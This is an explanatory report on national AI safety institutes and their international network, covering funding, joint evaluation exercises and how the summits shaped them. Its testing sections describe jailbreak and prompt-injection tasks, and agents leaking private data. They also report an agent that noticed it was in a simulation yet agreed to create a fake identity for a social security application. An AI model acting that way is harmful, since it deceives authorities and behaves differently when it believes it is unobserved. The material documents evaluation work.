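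The institute does a lot for such a small staff, but none of this work assesses how dangerous a particular frontier model is. In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office judged that the institute did not yet have enough people or money to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. It had paid NEC and other companies to develop a testing tool, which it then published under its own name. The Japanese test data it gave other countries came from another public body, the National Institute of Informatics. Nobody at the institute was checking models for backdoors or for attempts to steer users' opinions. As a result, according to the Cabinet Office, it had produced only guides for companies.

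The Cabinet Office was arguing for a larger institute, so it had a reason to stress these weaknesses. But its account matches the institute's own report, which lists the ability to evaluate AI in-house as a future goal.

Japan's government had already begun to spend more. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for a staff of 200, about as many as the British institute had. A supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, this is about £44 million, or two-thirds of what the British institute receives each year. But supplementary budgets are not regular funding, and the Cabinet Office said the government still had to work out how to provide steady funding for the institute.

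Recruitment will probably take longer. The draft plan sets a target of 60 staff within about a year and 100 within three, so the prime minister's goal of 200 is still far off. Japan is short of AI experts, and civil service pay makes it harder to attract them. A governing party committee proposed letting the institute pay more than the civil service. In the meantime, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend it 13 officials.

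The plan is to build a place to run evaluations first. Later tests would cover help with chemical and biological weapons, as well as deepfakes and copyright infringement. The governing party's committee also wants AI companies around the world to have their frontier models tested in Japan before release. So far the institute has a memorandum with Anthropic, signed in October 2025. The main subjects listed by the Cabinet Office are sharing information about evaluations, developing tests and exchanging views on where AI is heading, and they do not include access to unreleased models.

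Anthropic's Claude Mythos made better testing more urgent. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) reports that in June, six months after adopting its AI plan, Japan's government published a draft revision that gave the institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models. The cabinet approved the revision in July, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*. By then the institute had reorganised its six teams into three, one for strategy, one for evaluation and research, and one for security.

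Its purpose changed as well. According to the draft plan, the institute exists to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. *AISIの活動紹介* (Murakami [村上], 2026) uses the same wording to present a project to build safety and security benchmarks for Japanese generative AI. Like the American centre, J-AISI is now supposed both to test AI and to help the industry grow. These aims can support each other, since a company may find it easier to sell a system that has passed a trusted test, but they conflict when a system does badly.

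### Singapore's testing work

Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The government had launched the centre in June 2022 to develop technologies that protect private data and help people verify how AI systems perform, according to CIO World Asia's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022).

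The Digital Trust Centre already had a S$50 million grant from October 2022, which pays for all its work, according to its *About Us* page. It is unclear how much of this goes to AI safety, so the sum is a poor guide to the institute's size.

The institute started with four subjects: testing, the safe design and deployment of models, checks on AI-generated content, and policy. It works on them with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for digital industries, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. This gives its researchers direct access to policymakers but makes it hard to tell which results belong to the institute, the wider centre or the agency.

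Its most distinctive contribution is guidance on testing a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. A bank's chatbot, for example, may combine a model bought from a large developer with the bank's own instructions, documents and filters. A model that does well in laboratory tests could still give a customer wrong advice if the bank has supplied an outdated document, and a weak model may be safe enough if the filters around it work.

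AISI summarises the steps that the Singaporean institute recommends in its 2026 paper on the subject:

1. Identify the risks that matter for this system.
2. Build a test environment that resembles real use.
3. Put together test data that represent the people and tasks involved.
4. Choose measures that cover both the result and how the system reached it.
5. Combine fixed rules, AI graders and human judgement to score the answers.

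The fourth step matters most for agents. An agent might book the right flight but read private emails it did not need, which is unacceptable. A test of the booking alone would count this as a success.

This approach suits a country whose companies mostly build on models from abroad, because those companies can change their own instructions and filters but not how an American developer trains its model. The approach is less useful for finding out whether a new frontier model could help someone attack a power station, which is the kind of question the British institute was set up to answer.

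Singapore also runs a red-teaming challenge that brings together testers from several countries. J-AISI took Japanese security companies to the January 2026 session to learn about practical attacks. Singapore's institute has published reports on some of the Network's joint testing exercises. Araujo and colleagues could not tell in 2024 whether the new label had changed the centre's work. By 2026 there was clear evidence that the centre was working on evaluation.

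### Canada's research funding

Canada's institute mostly pays other people to do research. The American centre formerly used the same abbreviation, CAISI, so the two have been easy to confuse. The government set aside C$50 million for the institute in 2024. That November it signed a C$27 million agreement, running until March 2029, for AI safety research, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*.

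CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the institute's research programme. Its first ten grants, in June 2025, were worth C$100,000 each for one year. Brooks (2025) wrote in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that each grant could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. Davidson (2026) reported in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that the programme had awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects by the end of 2025.

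Two more rounds of funding followed in early 2026. In February, CIFAR committed C$1 million to four alignment projects as part of the Alignment Project, which the British institute leads. Each project can receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In March, CIFAR awarded a total of more than C$1 million to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

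Together these rounds funded 24 projects with about C$4.4 million, roughly a sixth of the value of the research agreement. Canada had spread its money across many small projects and kept most of it for later years. This is a sensible way to use a strong university system, and the grants may lead some young researchers to stay in the field. But C$100,000 buys very little computing power by the standards of an AI company. Research also takes time, so the grants are little help to a minister who needs to know this week whether a new model is dangerous.

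Araujo and colleagues listed evaluations as the Canadian institute's main activity because of its partnership with the UK. The institute's most visible work since then has been funding research, but it also studies evaluation. In 2026 it published a paper arguing that evaluators should be as open as possible about the aims and methods of their tests, and should withhold only details that could cause harm or spoil the test, such as questions about biological weapons or instructions for getting past a model's safeguards.

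Canada may do more testing in future. In October 2026 it renewed its partnership with the UK. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges about what frontier models can do and how to test them, but the two governments committed only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The agreement came with no new money.

### South Korea and Australia

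South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, six months after co-hosting the Seoul summit, and placed it inside a public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, a Japanese news report, describes the Korean institute's first technical workshop with J-AISI, which about 30 people attended in October 2026. The Korean researchers presented their AI safety policy studies, model evaluations and red teaming of multimodal systems. The institute is therefore doing technical work, although a workshop presentation is little evidence of how good its tests are.

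Australia started much later. Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute* reports that the government was recruiting a general manager and a head of research and testing around the start of 2026, and that the institute began work early that year. The wiki is not an official source, so these details are less certain than those for Japan or Canada. It describes the institute as a technical hub working alongside existing Australian regulators, which would fit the first-wave model. An institute still hiring its leaders at the start of 2026 could not be expected to publish major evaluations by the end of that year.

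A columnist argued in QOSHE's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (May 2026) that Australia's institute should receive up to A$100 million a year, more than three times the A$29.9 million that the government had reportedly set aside in total. The columnist's case was mainly that a stronger institute could help Australia become a leader in the growing business of making AI safe.

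## What does the international network of institutes do?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a forum where government testers compare their methods. Its members run the same tests on the same AI models, work out why their results differ and write advice for other testers. They have published three joint testing exercises since 2024, and in July 2026 they completed their first guide for outside evaluators. The Network does not approve or ban models, and each member decides what it tells the others.

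### From Seoul to San Francisco

In the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024, governments said that AI policy needed reliable, reproducible evidence and that they wanted compatible testing methods. The UK government's text lists steps they might take, such as exchanging evaluations and data sets, monitoring incidents, and telling one another about models' capabilities and risks. The governments would share information about models only "as appropriate", so the Statement did not oblige them to share anything.

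The Network that met in San Francisco six months later had ten founding members. Nine of them had signed in Seoul: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Kenya, the tenth, had not signed. Germany and Italy had signed but did not join, although both belong to the EU, which has its own seat. The same ten members were still listed in July 2026.

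The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common best practices for testing, including joint exercises;
- shared guidance, for example on how to interpret test results;
- inclusion, which means sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

Each of the four includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members could therefore start work without first agreeing on their obligations to one another, but none had grounds to complain if another shared very little.

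The United States was the network's first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The launch included more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI) and a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced systems, according to NIST's fact sheet. Donald Trump had won the American election two weeks earlier. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, saw the first real signs of collaboration but asked whether doubts about the American institute's future would hamper it.

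### Why governments test together

A model's test score depends on both the model and the testers' choices of prompt wording, settings, language and scoring method. If a Japanese institute and a British one get different scores for the same model, an official cannot tell whether the model is worse in Japanese, the institutes used different settings, or one of them made a mistake. The institutes can find out by running the same test and comparing their records.

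Joint testing also gives each institute access to skills it lacks. Few governments employ AI testers fluent in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, but the Network's members can cover all three between them.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (October–November 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B | One of three tests covered 14 languages | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual test | US, UK, Singapore |
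| Second (published February and June 2025) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | Singapore, with checks by Japan and Australia |
| Third, data leaks and fraud (published July 2025) | Two unnamed models | 9 | 156 tasks in each language | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Third, cybersecurity (published July 2025) | Two unnamed open models | Not a language test | 119 hacking tasks | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

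### One test, three results

The first exercise shows most clearly how the same test can give different results when different testers run it. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model made by Meta, on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, but this mattered little because they wanted to learn how to test together rather than discover anything new about Llama.

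One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. But Singapore scored the model at 89.9 per cent, the UK at 94.8 per cent and the United States at 96.4 per cent.

The three teams then shared their code and the model's answers, and read through the records together. They found two causes:

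- **Output parsing.** A program has to pick the final answer out of the model's text. If it picks the wrong number, it marks a correct solution as wrong.
- **Token limits.** A model that reasons at length can run out of space before it states its answer, and it then gets no credit for the reasoning.

Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, almost the same as the American one. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American score, more than the margins of error the two institutes reported (0.6 and 0.5 points), so the teams had explained most of the original gap but not all. Without the other two results, Singapore's team might never have suspected a problem, since its original score of 89.9 per cent was believable.

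On a second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, the teams differed on purpose. It tests whether a model can answer questions about a text and recognise when the text does not contain the answer. The score, called F1, combines precision (P), the share of the model's answer that is right, and recall (R), the share of the right answer that the model gives:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
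|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, adapted to the test | 82.7 |

All of these scores are valid. The British score shows what the model does with simple instructions, and the American score shows what it can do after experts have refined the prompt. A company choosing a model for its staff may care more about the British score, while a government that fears misuse needs the American one, because a determined attacker will also refine the prompt. The institutes concluded that testers should record such choices and could report a range of scores.

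The American team also ran the multilingual test, on which the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. This problem led to the next exercise.

### The same safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise and published a first account on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent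 crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran them on both models and had a third model grade the answers as acceptable or unacceptable. People from the institutes then graded the same answers, and the human grade counted when the two differed.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. Privacy was an exception, where both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

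The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Its most common error was missing harmful content that followed a warning. In one prompt, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the details helped the user go ahead.

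Translation also caused problems, because a safety test translated word for word can fail to test what it was meant to. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been legal.

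These results are only indicative, because the main figures come from a single run in each language and most languages had few graders. A difference of one or two points between languages means little, but the AI grader's weakness with warnings is harder to dismiss because it appeared in several languages.

### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore's institute led the strand on data leaks and fraud. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions, and some were harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting several messages from a file when one of them contained a password.

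One model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent, well below the rates in the second exercise. Not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not carry one out. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons. A low pass rate can therefore reflect incompetence as well as harmful behaviour. Seah and colleagues recommend separate rates for each kind of task, which would be more useful to anyone deciding whether an agent is safe to use.

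Grading was also harder. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually more lenient than the humans. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, which makes it hard to know how they would act outside one. One such agent agreed to create a fake identity and apply for a social security number, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly".

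The UK institute led the cybersecurity strand, which asked which settings matter. The testers changed one setting at a time and measured the effect on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. Most changes made little difference:

- Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect.
- A higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success rate but not the other's.
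- Extra tokens stopped helping before 1 million. One model ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling its limit to 5 million hardly improved its results.
- Results became more certain over the first five attempts at each task, and another five added little.

The choice of benchmark mattered most, since both models scored much lower on Cybench than on Intercode. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first exercise, where small differences moved scores by several points, because the gap on GSM8K came partly from faulty scoring and the larger gap on SQuAD 2.0 came from several prompt changes made together. The result on tokens may be out of date, since newer models can make use of the much higher token limits in the UK institute's own cyber tests.

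The institutes' directors discussed the findings in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They also had a research agenda, led by Australia and Canada, on the risks of AI-generated content (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). American officials attended, but the United States is not among the listed participants in the second or third exercise. It still had some influence, because the cybersecurity testers used the American centre's version of Cybench.

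Singapore and South Korea did their own follow-up on one problem from the third exercise. In June 2026, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a joint evaluation of agents that leak sensitive data during ordinary work, without any attacker. An agent may do this because it fails to recognize that the data are private or to identify who will read them.

### San Diego and the new name

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They confirmed the Network's new name, which no longer includes "safety", and the UK became coordinator. The UK government said the name reflected the Network's priorities and the need for measurement to keep up with the technology. Its press release is dated 9 December 2025, though some websites date the change to February 2026, perhaps because the Network published a widely shared post under the new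 name that month.

The February post, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists what the members agreed on in San Diego. Testers should know why they are running a test, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state how uncertain the results are and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The US agency NIST published the same list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, which suggests that the United States had not left the network.

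The members were unsure how much testers should reveal about dangerous abilities and how strict a standard template for test reports should be. They also disagreed about whether every test needs a risk model, an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Singapore, France and Canada later published papers on some of the open questions, and the safety unit of the EU's AI Office contributed to the same series, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*.

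### The guide for outside evaluators

The Network presented its first guide at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test AI models for governments and businesses without having built them. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which takes its author's name from the Network's new abbreviation, covers tests that a computer can score automatically, often with a second AI model as the grader. It builds on NIST's guidelines and takes an evaluator through these steps:

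1. Decide why the test is needed, for example to compare two models or to judge the risk of cyber misuse.
2. Define exactly what the test should measure, and what it leaves out.
3. Survey the existing benchmarks and inspect their questions. Reject those that are too easy or too hard, and check whether the model may have seen the answers in training.
4. Write down the whole procedure in advance, including the prompts, the settings and the scoring.
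5. Try to bring out the model's real ability, and record every change to the prompt and its effect.
6. Run the test, keep records and look for errors.

Several of these instructions address problems from the joint exercises. Under the guide, evaluators should always score different models in the same way, but may vary the prompts to see the best each model can do. This would settle the dispute over the SQuAD scores, since the American and British teams had in effect asked different questions. Evaluators should also check an AI grader against human judgements on a sample of answers, which would catch the kind of mistake the AI grader made with the lock of hair.

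The second step is not always obvious. A company that uses AI to sort job applications might care more about finding every good candidate or about keeping weak ones out. The same system could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so an evaluator who hasn't asked the company which matters more may report the wrong one.

The guide does not cover red teaming, studies of how much AI helps a person to do harm, or tests of how a model tends to behave, and it covers agents only in part. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so an evaluator can follow every step and still not know whether a score is cause for concern. AISI says the members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

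The Australian Department of Industry published the guidance, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, on 24 July 2026, while the government was still building its institute. New evaluators probably have the most to gain from it. Automated tests are likely to be among the first they run, and the guide could save them from repeating mistakes that better-funded institutes have already made.

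### Was the new name a retreat?

The network dropped "safety" from its name in San Diego in 2025, which can look like a retreat. The British and American institutes had done the same earlier that year. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the network's change as one of mandate as well as name. In 2024 the members said they would help governments understand the risks of AI and suggest solutions. Since then they have more often justified their work by saying that good measurement builds trust and helps people adopt AI.

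The other view is that the new name describes the work better. In its first exercise, held under the old name and with the United States as chair, the Network tested models on school mathematics and reading, and said it was not trying to produce safety findings. Later exercises used harmful prompts, but mainly to improve the tests. Members also kept studying harm after San Diego, as the Singaporean and Korean work on data leaks shows. Calling the body a network of safety institutes might also mislead the public into thinking that somebody was checking models on their behalf.

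The second view is more convincing for the joint exercises, because they were about measurement from the start. But the first view is right about the Network's ambitions. In 2024 the members said they would develop guidance together on subjects such as interpreting test results, but they left interpretation out of their first guide in 2026. Interpreting results involves making a judgement about safety, and governments with different policies would find it much harder to agree on that than on the format of a prompt.

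### What the UK and the US can share

The British and American institutes know more about unreleased models than most other members of the Network, because leading developers let them run tests before release. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests that they share a piece of information with the Network unless it could contain a company's secrets or, if leaked, help someone build more powerful AI or do harm. They might still give the information they withhold to a trusted ally. She suggests deciding unclear cases one by one.

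| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the Network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute | Early research results | Test results before a model's release |
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software such as Inspect | Detailed test methods | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |
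| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after a model's release | Model weights and other trade secrets |

Sharing work helps institutes adopt similar standards, which makes them easier for companies to work with and gives developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Smaller institutes can also build on the work of the British and American institutes instead of repeating it, and may trust those two larger institutes more as a result.

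Sharing information among the institutes could lead companies to stop cooperating. Companies give the institutes access voluntarily, and a developer may withdraw it if its secrets reach ten governments. Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Test methods are difficult to share safely because testers checking whether a model can help with a cyber attack have to work out how to get that help from it, and a criminal could use the same instructions.

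Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could leave every institute relying on the same research. The GSM8K result supports her warning. The members found the mistake because three teams had done the same work. If Singapore had tested Llama alone and sent its score to the others, every member would have had the wrong number.

Most of what the Network has published belongs in the first column of the table, or concerns tests on public benchmarks. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the institutes had no secrets to protect. This makes cooperation easy, but it leaves the Network least useful shortly before a dangerous model comes out, when governments most need information. The British institute cannot always fill that gap. In the access dispute of autumn 2026, it did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, so it had no results of its own to share.

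Thurnherr's categories depend on the institutes' need to keep companies' goodwill. She points out that the calculation would change if the institutes could compel companies to provide information. The EU's AI Office already has this power, but it would still have to protect trade secrets and prevent leaks.

### Cooperation outside the Network

Governments can share sensitive information in smaller groups. The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, and the Cabinet Office said they would use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have shared intelligence for decades and already have secure systems and rules for handling secrets, which a forum of technical institutes would have to build. But France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Kenya and the EU are outside this group,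 so the arrangement could leave six of the Network's ten members less well informed than the rest.

The two countries also plan to develop compatible security standards and identify areas for common international standards. This overlaps with the Network's work on testing, although a standard for securing an AI system differs from advice on measuring what it can do.

France held a wider and more political meeting on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of large AI companies. He said they had agreed on three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, faster warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The resulting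 text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), refers to a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe and widely available.

Seven companies signed the Paris call, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews (2026) reported that developers promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways of shutting their models down. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would collect the results that are not sensitive. The call takes up the questions about danger that the Network's first guide leaves out. The directory could help readers see when two evaluators reached different results for the same model, though they would need to know the methods to understand why.

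The French presidency's announcement included no timetable and no penalties for companies that break their promises. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked enforcement power. Governments also did not commit to a single method of oversight. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more technical exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. Burnham offered the British institute's expertise and planned to raise the subject at the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027.

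## Would these bodies have existed without the summits?

The British government would almost certainly have tested AI models without the summits, and the European Union would still have its AI Office. The American institute would probably have existed in some form. The International AI Safety Report would not exist, although the United Nations has since set up a scientific panel that does similar work. Instead of the Network, there might still be only a handful of agreements between pairs of governments.

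### How to judge something that did not happen

Nobody can observe 2023 and 2024 without the summits, so each of these answers is a counterfactual, a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. It helps to ask four separate questions about each body:

- Would it exist at all?
- Would it have started later?
- Would it have a different form, such as another name, subject or set of powers?
- Would the same countries take part?

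The answers can differ. A summit may bring an institute forward by a year even if the government would have founded it in the end. Four kinds of evidence can help:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from before the summit | The government wanted such a body anyway | Governments often shrink or drop their plans |
| Another law or order | Officials had to do the work in any case | The work may not need a separate institute |
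| Founders' accounts | Why the people in charge acted | Founders tend to credit their own government or project |
| Similar bodies without a summit | The need was strong enough on its own | Later bodies may have copied those from the summits |

A government that knows a summit is coming may hurry to have something to announce, so a decision made the week before can still be an effect of the summit. "Without the summits" therefore has to mean without the preparations too. The British government announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, so the summit could have influenced anything the government did after that.

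ChatGPT had governments worried about AI from late 2022, and that worry could also have produced both the summits and the institutes.

The table gives a verdict on each body. High confidence means several kinds of evidence agree. Medium means the evidence supports the verdict but has another plausible explanation, and low means dates are almost the only evidence.

| Body | Would it exist without the summits? | Likely difference | Confidence |
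|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Yes, as a testing team | Less permanent, perhaps with a broader job | High on existence, medium on form |
| US centre | Probably, as a testing programme | Another name, perhaps a later start | Medium |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Fewer links with foreign testers | High |
| Singapore's institute | Yes, as a research centre | No "AI safety institute" label | High |
| Japan's institute | Perhaps | Later, or part of another agency | Low |
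| Institutes in Canada, South Korea and France | Perhaps | Later, or part of another agency | Low |
| The Report | No, but the UN panel would probably exist | A later assessment with a wider scope | High on the Report, low on the delay |
| The Network | Probably not in this form | Agreements between fewer countries | Medium |

### The UK: from taskforce to institute

The British government announced and funded its Foundation Model Taskforce before it had announced a summit. Foundation models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of data and usable for many tasks. The government announced the taskforce in March 2023. In April it gave the taskforce an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*.

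The taskforce planned in April was quite different from an AI safety institute. It was supposed to build "sovereign" national capabilities and get businesses and public services to use the technology. Ministers wanted it to spend the money on infrastructure and public procurement, with the first pilots in public services within six months. They also mentioned safety, partly because they thought people would be slow to adopt systems they did not trust.

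By June the priorities had changed. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research "in the run up to the first global summit" a key focus for the coming months. Time reports that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised the government and later led negotiations at Bletchley, helped design the taskforce that spring. AI companies had also promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models by June. These access agreements, on which the institute still depends, therefore predate the Bletchley testing plan by more than four months.

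The planned summit may explain the taskforce's change of focus, but so may an earlier meeting. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting in Downing Street in May 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, after he had funded the taskforce and before he announced the summit. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress "was surprising even to them". Their warning may have led him both to call the summit and to turn the taskforce towards safety. If so, he might have changed the taskforce's focus even without a summit.

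Others outside government already had a testing body in mind. In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, Jack Clark (2023) suggested in July 2023 that the taskforce let government experts check a company's new model for dangerous uses before release. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a body would test. He also proposed that the taskforce download openly available models and test them on its own computers, which the institute now does.

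Most of the early hiring came before the institute existed. The department had only one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, according to the AI Security Institute. By November his team had a combined 150 years of experience in frontier AI, by his count, and by January it had 168 years. Some of these people may have joined because of the summit, but hiring them did not require an institute.

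The November change mainly affected the taskforce's status. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the institute "an evolution" of the taskforce, with the same chair, advisory board and core research team. The department kept two of the taskforce's jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities, as *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) also reported. The institute kept the safety research. The government promised to continue its 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

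Hogarth (2024) credits the summit with this change, writing in *Third progress report* that the meeting led ministers to "double down on the bet they had made" and give the taskforce a longer life and a larger mission. But Sunak had announced the institute in a speech the week before the summit, according to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, so the discussions at Bletchley cannot have caused the decision, though the preparations could have. Sunak was about to ask other governments and companies to support independent testing, and a permanent British institute made the request more credible.

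The taskforce also helped the summit. Its researchers opened the meeting with demonstrations of what AI models could do. Hogarth says the government meant these as proof that it could build the expertise to test the models. If the demonstrations worked, some of the credit given to the summit belongs to a body that already existed.

The UK would very probably have had a government team testing AI models in 2024, because it had the money, the staff and the companies' promises before Bletchley. It is less certain that the team would have lasted. The government modelled the team on the pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce, whose work was later transferred to other public bodies. Without a summit to prepare for, the AI team's work could also have been transferred, or the team could have spent more of its money on public services. The summit's main contribution was probably to make the team permanent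 and limit it to safety.

### The United States: an executive order and a London announcement

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud and disinformation and threaten national security. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, published the same day, described the order as a way to build the country's capacity to evaluate and reduce AI risks. The jobs of NIST, the standards agency, included writing standards for extensive red-team testing of AI systems before their public release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches US AI Safety Institute*.

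Two days later Vice President Harris announced an institute inside NIST while she was in London for the summit. Officials consistently linked it to the order:

- At Bletchley, the commerce secretary presented the institute as a way "to fulfill priorities of the Executive Order" (Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*).
- The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said that the announcement "coincides with" the summit.
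- Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, said in a podcast on Audioboom that the institute "came out of the executive order".
- A year later, the US Department of Commerce listed the institute among its achievements in carrying out the order.

These statements are good evidence that the work would have happened without the summits, but weaker evidence that the institute would have existed, since NIST could have written guidelines and tests with its existing teams. American officials also had a reason to credit their own president instead of a meeting in another country.

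The name suggests British influence. Sunak announced an "AI Safety Institute" in late October, and Harris used the same name for the American institute within a week. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) mentions the UK's "planned" institute and says the two would share information. Two governments are less likely to independently choose the same name in the same week than to independently develop similar tests. Araujo and colleagues note that people typically attribute the institute model to the UK.

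The timing of Harris's announcement does not prove that the summit led to the institute. On the same occasion, she presented draft rules for how federal agencies should use AI, a $200 million commitment by ten foundations and a plan to block fraudulent phone calls. The American government did not need a British summit to regulate its own agencies. Governments often save announcements for big events, so the summit may have affected when the institute was announced but not whether it was created.

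The institute may also have grown out of the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from American developers in July 2023, which included a promise to test their models. Rob Reich, a political scientist who later joined the institute, says in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the institute's main purpose was to design and run the tests these commitments required. Someone would have had to do that work even without the summit.

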